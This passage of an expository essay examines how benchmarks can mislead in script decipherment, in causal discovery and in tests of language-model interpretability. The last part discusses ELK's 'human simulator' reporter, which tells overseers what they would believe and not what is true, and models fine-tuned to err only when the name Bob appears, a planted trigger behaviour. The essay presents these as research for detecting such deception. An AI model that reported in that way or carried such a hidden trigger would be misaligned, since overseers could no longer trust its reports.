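where E(i) and E(j) are the vectors of the sound and the letter, and T sets how strongly the program prefers close matches. Training rewards confident matches. It penalises the program for losing sounds and for matching less of the text than a share that the user sets. With an unread language the user has to guess that share, and the penalty pushes the program to find matches even if the two languages have nothing in common.

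Luo and colleagues tested the program on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read. They removed the word breaks, or restored a random portion of them, and tried three related languages. A prediction counted as a hit if the program ranked the right stem among its top ten candidates and the matched stretch began at the right letter.

| Known language | No word breaks | 75% of word breaks | All word breaks | No word breaks, but letter sounds known |
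|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Old Norse | 21.3% | 43.5% | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| Old English | 4.6% | 25.0% | 47.2% | 49.7% |

In the test that paired Ugaritic with Hebrew, where the word breaks were given, the program's first guess was right for 77.8% of words, compared with 65.9% for the 2019 program.

The Gothic results depend heavily on the choice of known language. Old English is related to Gothic, but the program was nearly useless with it when given no word breaks and no knowledge of the letters' sounds. The 82.0% for Proto-Germanic is also a poor guide to what a lost language would allow. Linguists reconstructed Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of the Germanic languages, by comparing its descendants, including Gothic, so the word list already contained some of what the program had to find. A lost language couldn't inform a reconstruction in this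 way, because nobody can read it.

Luo and colleagues also removed individual assumptions to see what each contributed. With Old Norse and 75% of the word breaks, the program scored 43.5% with all the assumptions in place and 30.7% without the phonetic features. When they removed the penalty for losing sounds, the score fell to zero. Removing that penalty made no real difference when the letter sounds were known in advance. A user who starts with no knowledge of the sounds therefore depends on the assumption behind the penalty, which may not hold for a new pair of languages.

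### A partial answer key for Iberian

Iberian was a language of ancient Spain, and scholars can pronounce its inscriptions but not understand them. They worked out the sounds partly from coins inscribed in two scripts. They also know some personal names from a Latin bronze tablet recording a grant of Roman citizenship to Iberian soldiers. Luo and colleagues used these names as a partial answer key. They gave their program 64 Latin stems that scholars had already linked to Iberian name elements, and the correct match was among its ten best guesses 60% of the time. When the program also had the sounds of the letters, the figure rose to 75%.

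Picking ten of the 64 stems at random would include the right one at most 16% of the time, so the program had found real regularities in an undeciphered language. But a name in a Latin inscription is a Roman clerk's attempt to spell what he heard. Matching it with the Iberian spelling tests whether the program can line up sounds, most of which scholars already knew. It doesn't test whether the program can find the meaning of an Iberian word through a related language, which decipherment still requires. The closest evidence on that task is the Gothic scores with known letter sounds, which fell to about 50% for the more distant relative, and Iberian may have no known relative.

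To look for a related language, Luo and colleagues plotted how much of a lost text the program matched at each level of confidence, reasoning that a closer relative should allow more matches at high confidence. This measure correctly picked out the Germanic languages for Gothic and the Semitic ones for Ugaritic. For Iberian, no language clearly stood out. Basque, the most popular candidate, did slightly better than the rest, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its similar sounds and perhaps a few shared words for numbers.

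However, the Gothic test of this measure was easier than it looks. The Germanic word lists contained only stems already matched with words in the Gothic texts, using Wiktionary's records of which words descend from which. The lists for the unrelated languages were about the same length, but they contained about 600 of the most frequent stems in each language's translation of Genesis, whether or not those stems had a match in Gothic. Related languages would probably still have an advantage if all the lists were drawn up in the same way, but a smaller one.

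Nobody can prepare such a list for Iberian. For Basque, Luo and colleagues used words of unknown origin from an etymological dictionary, to give Basque a better chance of matching. Many of those words would have no Iberian partner even if the languages were related, so a true relative might also have failed to stand out. The result agrees with the prevailing view that Iberian has no living relative, but adds little support for it.

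### Hebrew in the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is a 240-page book in a script found nowhere else, and radiocarbon dating places it between 1404 and 1438. Its language is unknown, if it has one. Several people have claimed to read it, but other scholars have refuted many of the claims. In *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script* (2016), Hauer and Kondrak approached the manuscript with three methods for identifying the language behind a substitution cipher.

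The simplest method compares letter frequencies by rank: how common the most frequent sign is, how common the second is, and so on, regardless of which signs they are. The next method looks at repetition within words. For example, "seems" contains two letters twice and one letter once, a pattern that survives both substitution and scrambling. The most thorough method deciphers the text into every candidate language and picks the one in which the result is most probable, based on pairs of adjacent letters.

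Hauer and Kondrak tested these methods on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 380 languages. They used part of each translation as the language sample and enciphered another part.

| Method | Works if letters are scrambled | Right language in the test | Result on the manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies | Yes | 67.9% | Mazatec, a language of Mexico |
| Repetition patterns | Yes | 85.5% | Hebrew |
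| Trial decipherment | No | 97.1% | Hebrew and Esperanto near the top |

The 97% accuracy and the suggestion of Hebrew come from different methods, though a reader of the abstract, which mentions both, could easily take the first as a measure of confidence in the second. The 97% is for trial decipherment, which relies on letters being in their normal order. Hauer and Kondrak suspected that the manuscript's letters were not. They searched for the alphabetical order that best fitted its words and found that on average less than one pair of letters per word was out of place, compared with about 2.5 for English. The words look as if somebody had sorted their letters, so the system they used to read the manuscript identifies languages by repetition patterns, the method that scored 85.5%.

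Hauer and Kondrak argue that the two most accurate methods both support Hebrew, but it is hard to give both results full weight. If the letters are scrambled, there is no reason to expect a match from trial decipherment, which compares their order with that of ordinary Hebrew. If they are in order, trial decipherment should have produced readable Hebrew without any unscrambling. Its ranking of languages also changed with the settings, and it favoured Esperanto, which did not exist until the nineteenth century. They suggest that Esperanto's very regular word endings suit the manuscript's repetitive words. This sensible explanation also shows that a language can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the text's origin.

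The repetition patterns are better evidence. Hebrew's distance from the manuscript was 0.020, against 0.048 for the runner-up, and none of the other 379 languages was as close to Hebrew as the manuscript was. But the next three candidates were Malay in Arabic script, Arabic and Amharic. Malay is unrelated to the other three languages, though all four use scripts that give few vowels, or none, a letter of their own, which tends to reduce repetition within words. The method may therefore have detected a type of script. Hauer and Kondrak allow for this in their conclusion, which mentions "Hebrew, or another abjad script" (an abjad writes only consonants).

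### What the cipher test left out

In the test of 380 languages, the true language was always on the list. A method that ranks candidates will put one of them first even when all of them are wrong, and the test didn't measure how well the best wrong language scores when the right one is missing. Hauer and Kondrak could have measured this by removing each language from the list before testing its cipher. They could also have tested meaningless text, because some researchers, including Gordon Rugg in 2004, have argued that the Voynich manuscript is an elaborate hoax. Others have found long-range patterns in its words that look more like real language.

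The sample and the cipher also came from the same translation, so they shared a spelling system, a period and a subject. No such sample exists for a fifteenth-century book of unknown contents. Hauer and Kondrak did run a harder test with scrambled letters in five European languages, taking their samples mostly from parliamentary debates and their ciphers from Wikipedia. They identified the language of 49 out of 50 ciphers from repetition patterns. Given the language, their system recovered 93.8% of the words, or 73.1% when the vowels had also been removed. These results show that the system works on ciphers of the kind it assumes.

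Hauer and Kondrak deciphered ten pages of the manuscript itself into English, Italian, Latin, Hebrew and Arabic and counted how many of the resulting words existed. Hebrew did significantly better than the other four. But when they removed the vowels from English, Italian and Latin, those languages reached similar levels. Short strings of consonants match many words, particularly if the solver may also reorder the letters. Hauer and Kondrak then rejected the three European languages because the languages' repetition patterns were a poor fit, so the count of real words added little to the evidence they already had.

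None of the output was grammatical or made consistent sense. A native speaker said that the first line was not quite a coherent sentence. After a few spelling corrections, Google Translate turned it into passable English about a woman making recommendations to a priest, but translation software is designed to produce fluent sentences and can do so even when the input makes little sense. In a section with drawings of plants, the system found words such as "farmer", "light", "air" and "fire", which would suit a medieval herbal but also many other books.

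Hauer and Kondrak acknowledge much of this. They note that their system handles only simple substitution, that any transcription of the manuscript involves guesswork, and that earlier claims also rested on short passages. They also accept that their results may be "artifacts of the combinatorial power of anagramming and language models". The manuscript's tens of thousands of letters exceed the unicity distance for a simple key, but choosing a new letter order and new vowels for each word uses up much of the redundancy that would expose a wrong key. A coherent page would still be strong evidence, but the system did not produce one.

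### The Indus script

The Indus civilisation flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now Pakistan and north-western India. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) reports that it left about 4,000 inscribed objects, mostly seals, tablets and pottery, with fewer than five signs each on average. No one has found an inscription in two languages, and scholars don't know what language the people spoke.

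Recent claims to have read the Indus script contradict each other. Yajnadevam (2024), in *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, treated all the inscriptions as one large cryptogram of the kind Shannon described, and read the signs as consonants and vowels that spell Sanskrit. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced a different reading, in which most signs stand for whole words and the language is Old Tamil. Raj and a collaborator had worked with the AI model Claude, and said they could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions.

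National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes how they did it. Claude first replied that the task was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone. Raj pointed out that Linear B had been deciphered without one, and they set out to imitate that work. They assumed that many seals carry names and titles, and identified a common layout of an opening sign, a middle, a count and a closing sign. The AI then judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and found the words for it in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a group of languages of eastern and central India. Finally, Claude assessed which language's personal names best fitted the seals. Raj reports that Tamil's did, and that "Sanskrit and Munda fall short". The preprint assigns meanings to 150 signs, which make up 86% of the legible signs on the inscriptions.

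The assumption about names is disputed. *Asynchronous Barter, Periodic Reconciliation* (2026), a study of Indus trade, argues that the inscriptions lack the names of people and places, and that the animal on a seal identified the seal's owner. It bases this partly on how short and repetitive the texts are, and partly on earlier research that linked the signs to the control of trade. Neither side can settle the dispute from the inscriptions alone until the signs can be read.

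### Scrambled signs and a swapped language

As a control, Raj's team scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals gave no readings, the pattern in the real ones was probably genuine. This control can show that the order of the signs matters to the method, but the order may matter for reasons unrelated to Tamil. If a reading requires an opening sign at one end and a closing sign at the other, scrambling will destroy it whatever the language. Raghavendra (2026) had made this point about shuffled texts three months earlier in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*. A shuffle shows that the original order was not random, but that order could come from grammar, a ritual sequence or the boxes on an administrative form.

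Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that somebody could get good results by choosing names that are easy to picture, and tried a different control. Garlapati applied Raj's code to Japanese, keeping the signs in place and changing only the language. Japanese has no plausible connection with the Indus valley, so a sound method should have failed, but the same seal could be "read" in Japanese too. Garlapati concluded that the script "has not been cracked". National Geographic reports that others also said the code did not hold up in their own tests.

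The Japanese reading shows that a reading of a seal is easy to produce, so the number of readable inscriptions is weak evidence. It would refute the claim that Tamil fits *better* than other languages only if Japanese did about as well as Tamil over the whole set of seals, with the same freedom to interpret the pictures. Raj's comparison with Sanskrit and Munda was a kind of swapped-language control, but it covered only three languages. One of them had to come first, and Tamil could have done so because its list of names is longer or contains more fish and stars. Luo and colleagues' closeness measure had the same weakness, since the lists for the related languages differed from the others in more than their language.

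A stronger version would test several dozen languages that cannot be right, using name lists of equal size with meanings equally easy to depict. It would also fix the meaning of each sign before looking at the lists. If Tamil still came out well ahead of all the others, Raj's claim would deserve serious attention. The dispute was continuing as of 4 December 2026. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who has studied the Indus script since the 2000s, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand, but that the work needed rigour and peer review.

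### Reading signs that record no language

Raghavendra took the idea of a negative control further by building SIGIL, a script that certainly has no correct reading. It is a system of emblems for an imaginary administration. Its 3,000 short texts record things such as a god, a guild, a rank or a quantity of goods. Every text has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. Raghavendra gave it 419 signs and an average of 4.6 signs per text, much like the Indus inscriptions.

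A program then searched for keys that assigned each sign a letter, so that the texts would split into dictionary words. The search followed Yajnadevam's approach as far as its published details allowed, and Raghavendra decided the rest. In one test the program used all the texts to find a key. In another it used only some of them, then tried the key on the others.

| Reading of SIGIL | Texts readable with random keys | With the best key for all texts | Held-back texts |
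|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.5% | 83.0% | 74.2% |
| Tamil | 9.5% | 67.7% | 44.1% |
| Sanskrit, one letter per sign | 5.8% | 88.1% | 61.0% |
| Sanskrit, with flexible spelling and grammar | 27.9% | 97.1% | 93.2% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where a sign could stand for a consonant with or without the vowel *a*, similar sounds could replace each other, and words could take Sanskrit endings and merge where they met. With this freedom, 93% of the held-back texts could be read in a language they are not written in. Testing a key on new texts normally guards well against a solution tailored to old ones, and it did expose some of the weakness of the stricter readings. It fails here because the new texts allow the same free choices as the old.

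Comparing the keys was more revealing. Raghavendra drew six random resamples of the texts and searched for a flexible Sanskrit key in each. Every key made more than 93.5% of the texts readable, but the six agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values. For signs that occurred once or twice, the keys agreed less often than random assignments would. Anyone can run this check on a real script without knowing the correct key. If a decipherer's values change with each sample, the decipherer has not found the key. Agreement would not prove a key right, however, because a method can fail consistently, as UnionCom did on one data set.

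These false readings occurred even though SIGIL is much longer than the unicity distance. Letting each of 419 signs stand for any of 26 letters gives a key of about 1,970 bits. Dividing that by the redundancy of English, 3.2 bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 615 signs, and SIGIL has 13,717. But the 3.2 bits assume a solver who accepts only sensible English and requires the whole text to make sense. Raghavendra's program accepted any string of dictionary words, sensible or not, and the score was the share of texts it could split into such strings. Both concessions lower the effective redundancy, which raises the length of text required. A decipherer who applies a looser standard therefore can't rely on Shannon's figure.

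SIGIL also bears on whether the Indus signs record a language. Steve Farmer and colleagues argued in 2004 that they don't record one, and several later studies answered with statistics. One measured how unpredictable each sign is given the one before it, and found the Indus signs in the same range as natural languages. SIGIL falls in that range too, between English letters and English words. A published classifier assigns it to "writing: syllables". Raghavendra found six published tests whose Indus results could be reproduced exactly. SIGIL got the same verdict as the Indus signs on all six, although one verdict was that both are non-linguistic.

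Raghavendra designed SIGIL with these tests in mind, so it can't show how often real emblem systems would pass them. It does show that a system that encodes no language can pass. It therefore remains open whether the Indus script has a correct reading at all, which was never in doubt for Gothic.

Raghavendra would be more impressed by a proposal that fixed its sign values in advance, read new inscriptions, favoured one language over comparable alternatives, and predicted something archaeologists could check. Raj's method could also be tested against a hidden answer, but Linear B would be a poor choice because Claude already knows a good deal about how it was deciphered, as Raj's own account makes clear. The test's designers would have to invent a script, use it to write names from a real language, and mix in seals like SIGIL's that contain no names.

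## Recovering causal graphs from simulated data

Anyone who invents a script to test a decipherer must ensure that its construction doesn't reveal the answer. Researchers in causal discovery have studied this danger in unusual detail. Their programs are designed to infer from a table of measurements which variables cause which, so the hidden answer is a graph of causes rather than a correspondence between two descriptions. The field still shows most precisely how a benchmark can leak its answer, because researchers generate the test data themselves and can trace a leak to a particular step of the simulation.

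### How researchers simulate a test

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The usual tests use graphs without loops, so there is always a *causal order*, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Scientists rarely know the whole graph for a real system with many variables. Researchers therefore simulate systems of their own:

1. Draw a random graph, for example with 50 variables and 100 arrows.
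2. Give each arrow a random weight, often between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5.
3. Compute each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes, plus random noise of its own.
4. Repeat step 3 to produce about 1,000 rows of data, and give the method these rows without the graph.
5. Count the arrows that the method missed, added or reversed.

Such data do not always settle which way an arrow points. If A causes B and B causes C, then A does not help predict C once B is known. The same is true if both arrows are reversed. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and choosing among them is like choosing among the relabellings of the ring of four states. If the noise follows bell curves of unknown and unequal widths, a method cannot make that choice from the data without further assumptions. Yet NOTEARS, a program introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2018,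 came very close to recovering the whole graph in tests of this kind.

### Sorting variables by variance

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) traced this success to a shortcut. The data were simulated from directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are graphs of arrows without loops, and a variable's variance tended to increase along the causal order. They measured this tendency with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. At 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order. At 0.5, the variances are uninformative, and at 0, variance always falls along these paths. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones.

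Variance grows because each variable gets some from its causes and adds its own noise. If an arrow's weight has an absolute value above 1, the effect normally varies more than the cause, and weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2 exceed 1 two-thirds of the time. With a smaller weight, the added noise is often enough to make the effect vary more anyway. When a cause has no causes itself, its effect has the higher variance with a probability of more than 93%. Influences along different paths could cancel out, but they rarely do when a simulator draws every weight independently.

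To test how well a method could do using this pattern alone, Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to predict each variable from those before it, dropping predictors that contribute little. On random graphs with 50 variables, this baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related program. They then *standardised* the same data, rescaling every variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After this change, the baseline did no better than sorting at random, and NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

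A team that exploited the shortcut also won a 2019 competition on climate data. The shortcut still turns up in new benchmarks. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for simulating time series, measured an average varsortability of 0.93 in its raw data. On that data, the sort-and-regress baseline had an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. DYNOTEARS, the version of NOTEARS for time series, scored 0.99. The toolkit now includes standardised data and runs the baseline by default, so users can see how much of a score the shortcut might explain.

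### Two variables and a change of units

Suppose A has a variance of 1, and B equals A plus noise that also has a variance of 1, so B has a variance of 2. NOTEARS uses a squared-error score, which adds up the variance that each variable's supposed causes leave unexplained, so a lower score is better.

- If A causes B, nothing explains A, which contributes 1, and the noise in B contributes another 1. The score is 2.
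- If B causes A, nothing explains B, which contributes 2, and predicting A from B leaves 0.5. The score is 2.5.

The method picks the right arrow. Now suppose a scientist measures A in, say, millimetres instead of centimetres. The values of A grow tenfold and their variance a hundredfold, so the right arrow scores 100 + 1 = 101 and the wrong one scores 2 + 50 = 52. The method now picks the wrong arrow because its score is lower, although only the units have changed. If the scientist standardises both variables, both arrows score 1.5 and the method cannot distinguish them.

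Researchers disagree about why NOTEARS fails on standardised data. Reisach and colleagues argue that high-variance variables attract arrows in the first steps of its search. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, describe a rival explanation by Ng and colleagues, that the method should not be expected to work after standardising because its squared-error score assumes that every variable has the same amount of noise, and standardising breaks this assumption. Ng and colleagues also gave examples where such methods do badly despite high varsortability. On either explanation, the high benchmark scores depended on the scale of the simulated variables. A user whose variables are in kilograms, dollars and degrees has no reason to think that their scale has the same property.

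### Patterns that survive standardising

Many researchers responded by standardising their simulated data, but this removes only part of the pattern. An example is a chain in which each variable equals the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1.

| Position in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, raw data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Variance, standardised data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
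| Correlation with the variable before, raw or standardised | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| The same correlation if the simulator standardises at every step | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The correlations rise along the chain because each variable's own noise makes up a smaller share of its variance than it did for the variable before. Standardising doesn't change correlations, so a method can still guess the chain's direction by assuming that they increase along it. Reisach and colleagues showed in a 2021 paper that this rule beats chance, even though a chain and its reverse belong to the same equivalence class.

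Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended the idea to whole graphs. They found that R², the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict, also tends to increase along the causal order. A second baseline, which sorts by R² instead of variance, works equally well on raw and standardised data. When the pattern was strong, this baseline matched or beat FGES, an established search method. They also proved that, with large enough weights, the share of variance due to noise shrinks towards zero along a chain, so variables far down the chain are almost entirely determined by their causes.

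Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, therefore moved the rescaling inside the simulator. Their simulator, iSCM, standardises each variable before it affects any others, which keeps the correlations in the table's last row constant. They proved that, for graphs whose links form no closed circuits, no one can recover more than the equivalence class from linear data of this kind, even if they know the range of the weights. With ordinary standardised data, someone who knows that range can sometimes recover some of the directions too.

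In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) found that iSCM leaves the opposite pattern in denser graphs, where R² tends to fall along the causal order. The simulator from Andrews and Kummerfeld's *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) had lower R²-sortability than two common alternatives, but when Herman and colleagues tested it, its variances fell strongly along the causal order. Their own simulator draws weights from a distribution that depends only on how many direct causes a variable has. R² still falls slightly along the order, but they argue that this is natural because a variable with many effects is easy to predict from those effects.

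Herman and colleagues also ran several discovery methods on each simulator's data. NOTEARS performed best on ordinary raw data, but its performance fell far more than any other method's under every repair. BOSS, a search method, led on the repaired data but did notably worse with Herman and colleagues' simulator than with the others. The designers' choice of repair therefore affects the apparent size of BOSS's lead.

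Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, conjecture that designers can move artefacts around but never eliminate them. They point out that iSCM restricts the weights to a smaller range, in which influences more often nearly cancel out and a real arrow leaves little trace in the data. This puts methods that look for such traces at a disadvantage. The history of repairs so far fits the conjecture, though nobody has proved it.

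### Clues in the shape of the graph

All these repairs change the weights and the noise but keep the random graphs. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues showed in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) that these graphs also contain a clue to the causal order. They call two variables relatives if they share an ancestor, counting each variable as its own ancestor. Suppose that A and B both cause C. A's relatives are A and C, B's are B and C, and C's are all three. Sorting by the number of relatives correctly puts C last. A method can estimate a variable's number of relatives from data by counting the variables it correlates with.

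This clue is strong in standard random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, a range that includes many published tests. It remained in standardised data and in data from all three repaired simulators. On the standardised and iSCM data, with one or two arrows per variable, a baseline that sorts by relatives performed almost as well as FLOP, the best program in the comparison.

Unlike variance, the true number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, because any variable that shares an ancestor with a cause also shares it with the cause's effects. A method that uses this number is therefore relying on real evidence about causes, at least if no unmeasured variable is involved. But other graphs may offer less of this evidence. In a chain, every variable is a relative of every other, so they all have the same number. On the scale where 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect,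 graphs from real applications ranged from 0.50 for a network of 11 proteins to 0.96 for a production line.

Kugler and colleagues showed that changing the simulated graphs can reverse a ranking of methods. They compared FLOP, which aims only to find the right equivalence class, with DirectLiNGAM, which can in theory find the complete graph if the noise does not follow a bell curve. In their tests, FLOP picked a graph at random from the class it found. FLOP was still more accurate on random graphs with such noise, because these graphs tend to have small equivalence classes, which left few arrows to chance. They then replaced the random graphs with chains of 50 variables, each with an equivalence class of 50 graphs, and kept everything else the same. DirectLiNGAM was more accurate on the chains, because FLOP found the links but guessed their directions.

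### Systems with known causes

Herman and colleagues argue that rising variance is unphysical because a variable's place in the graph is partly the scientist's choice. If a scientist leaves the first variable out of the chain in the table, the second has no cause in the new graph, but its variance is still 2, so we can't tell from a variable's variance how many ancestors it has. But the shortened chain is still in order of variance, so the argument doesn't rule out rising variance in real data.

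Lohse and Wahl measured varsortability in real systems. Some of their data came from the light tunnel and wind tunnel that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built for *The Causal Chambers*. In each device, a computer sets some variables and measures others, and Gamella and colleagues checked the causal graph experimentally. Varsortability was at least 0.90 in 16 of the 17 data sets from these devices. On the Danube, where Lohse and Wahl assumed that upstream flow affects downstream flow, it was 0.07, and sorting by increasing variance did slightly worse than sorting at random. On three stretches of the Colorado, varsortability was between 0.29 and 0.43. They suggest that turbulence and other noise build up in the devices, while extreme flows affect a river's speed less as it widens. Real variances can therefore be strongly ordered, but the order depends on the system.

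The protein network gives little support to simulated rankings either. Biologists broadly agree on its 17 arrows, and Reisach and colleagues measured its varsortability at only 0.57. A graph with no arrows would have 17 errors. In the 2023 tests, the best method averaged 11.4 errors and random sorting averaged 16.2, so the gap between methods was smaller than in simulation. *CausalRivers* (2025) tested methods on a large collection of real river data and found that many established methods underperform and that simple baselines occasionally match them.

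*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and on real data. The simulations included 100 everyday processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects people indoors, and 100 systems based on scientific formulas. FoundCause, TabCausal and CDFM are neural networks pretrained for causal discovery on large collections of simulated or mixed systems. The table gives their average F1 scores on data without interventions.

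| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause led on every kind of simulation, including the two designed to be realistic, but its score fell by two-thirds on real data. CDFM's score barely dropped, and it came first on real data. A method trained on simulations might do well in tests only because the tests resemble its training data, so Li and colleagues compared results on simulated systems inside and outside the range of each method's documented training. The difference was modest, so this resemblance probably doesn't explain much of FoundCause's lead on simulations.

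The real-data column is weaker evidence than the others because it covers only 13 data sets, and a few of them dominate the averages. Also, nobody has verified that the published graphs are the only correct ones, and errors in reference answers can change a ranking, as they did with the Bulgarian dictionary. Still, the simulated results clearly did not indicate that FoundCause would do so badly on real data.

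Rankings of methods have carried over from generated to real data in at least one related task. *iTAG* (2026) generates texts that describe a causal graph chosen in advance, to test programs that extract causes from writing. Methods that did relatively well on these texts also did relatively well on real ones, with a correlation of at least 0.92 for graphs of equal size. The comparison covered only three methods and graphs of up to ten variables. People and detection software could barely tell the generated texts from real ones.

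Designers can also adjust a simulator until methods score similarly on its data and on real data. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) did this with nine methods and the Tübingen pairs, which are real pairs of variables in which the cause is known. The paper acknowledges that the resulting match isn't evidence that the simulator is realistic, since the tuning was meant to produce it. A fairer check would use methods left out of the tuning.

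### When the real data have the same pattern

Kugler and colleagues question whether designers should remove these patterns at all. Every method needs assumptions that data can't confirm. DirectLiNGAM, for example, assumes that the noise is not normally distributed. They see no principled reason to accept that assumption but dismiss rising variance along the causal order as an artefact, particularly as some real systems have that property. They also point out that scientists often know when they took each measurement. Since causes come before effects, this gives them a causal order directly, and a test that withholds it may be harder than the real task.

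This is a good reason to state such a pattern as an assumption, but it doesn't validate benchmark scores that depended on an unnoticed pattern. A user also has to judge whether the assumption holds, and varsortability can't be calculated without the true graph. Using the same units throughout doesn't guarantee that it holds. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far each dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may vary less than the cause.

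Lohse and Wahl accept that a physical reason may justify sorting by variance, in either direction, but add that such a reason might make causal discovery unnecessary. For example, someone who expects variance to fall along the Danube because the river widens towards its mouth already knows which way it flows.

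## Language models with planted knowledge and behaviours

Researchers could check some causal graphs by experimenting on a wind tunnel, but claims about what a language model knows or intends are harder to check. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it uses to compute what to write next. Several methods are meant to translate these numbers into human terms, for instance to show that a model considers its own answer false. Nobody knows the correct correspondence between a deployed model's internal states and human concepts, so researchers test the methods on models in which they have planted specific knowledge or behaviours.

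### A diamond and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system takes the actions whose video looks best. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video, the system must represent the fact that the camera would no longer show what was really in the room. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

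An obvious approach is to train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers for scenes simple enough to understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

- The *direct translator* finds the internal states that represent the diamond and converts them into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the room.
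- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right. They disagree when a thief has fooled the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator matches those answers better because it copies the mistakes.

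In the ring of four states, several maps also had a perfect internal score. Unlike those maps, the two reporters give different answers to some questions, but nobody can check those answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. De Blanc looked for the same kind of map, but he could write down both of his models.

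Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training produce the translator rather than the simulator. Penalising complexity favours the simulator once the system is large enough. The translator needs only the definitions of some concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But those definitions get longer as the system's own model becomes more detailed, going from solid objects to atoms to fields, and the simulator stays the same size. The researchers also found counterexamples to several other penalties, though they thought penalising computing time might work with the right training data. They wanted a method with no conceivable counterexample, which is a stricter standard than success in tests.

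Both reporters would get full marks on a benchmark made only of questions that people answer correctly. To tell them apart, designers need questions that people answer incorrectly but whose correct answers the designers know.

### Networks built around a known program

The most exact answer keys come from networks that researchers construct themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. For example, if the program calculates the share of letters so far that are *x*, the compiler determines which activations mark each *x* and which hold the share. A researcher can then check a method's interpretation of the network variable by variable.

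Compiled weights look little like trained ones, and the paper acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024) provides somewhat more realistic networks, 85 small transformers whose weights were learned through training. The training ties each part of a network to a variable in a compiled program. It copies the value of a part from one run of the network into another, and adjusts the network until its output changes as the program's output would if the matching variable were copied in the same way.

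Another model in the collection was trained to implement a circuit that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2, an early language model, predicts which name completes a sentence. The circuit is still a hypothesis about GPT-2. If a method finds it in the new model, that shows the method can find circuits of this kind, but not that GPT-2 contains one.

These tests are good at exposing faulty methods because errors are easy to see. A success is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models, because the designers assigned each variable to particular parts of the network, and a model that learned its concepts from ordinary text may not separate them as neatly.

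### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted systematic errors in real language models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition questions, the rule for Bob is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 34 = 56 counts as true. In another set, the rule places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The team fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

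They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer and score a statement as true or false. In the most demanding test, a probe learned only from Alice's easy questions and had to judge Bob's hard ones. Since Alice's answers are true, the probe might learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say, an ambiguity much like that between the two reporters.

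To measure success, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of a gap each probe recovered:

(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

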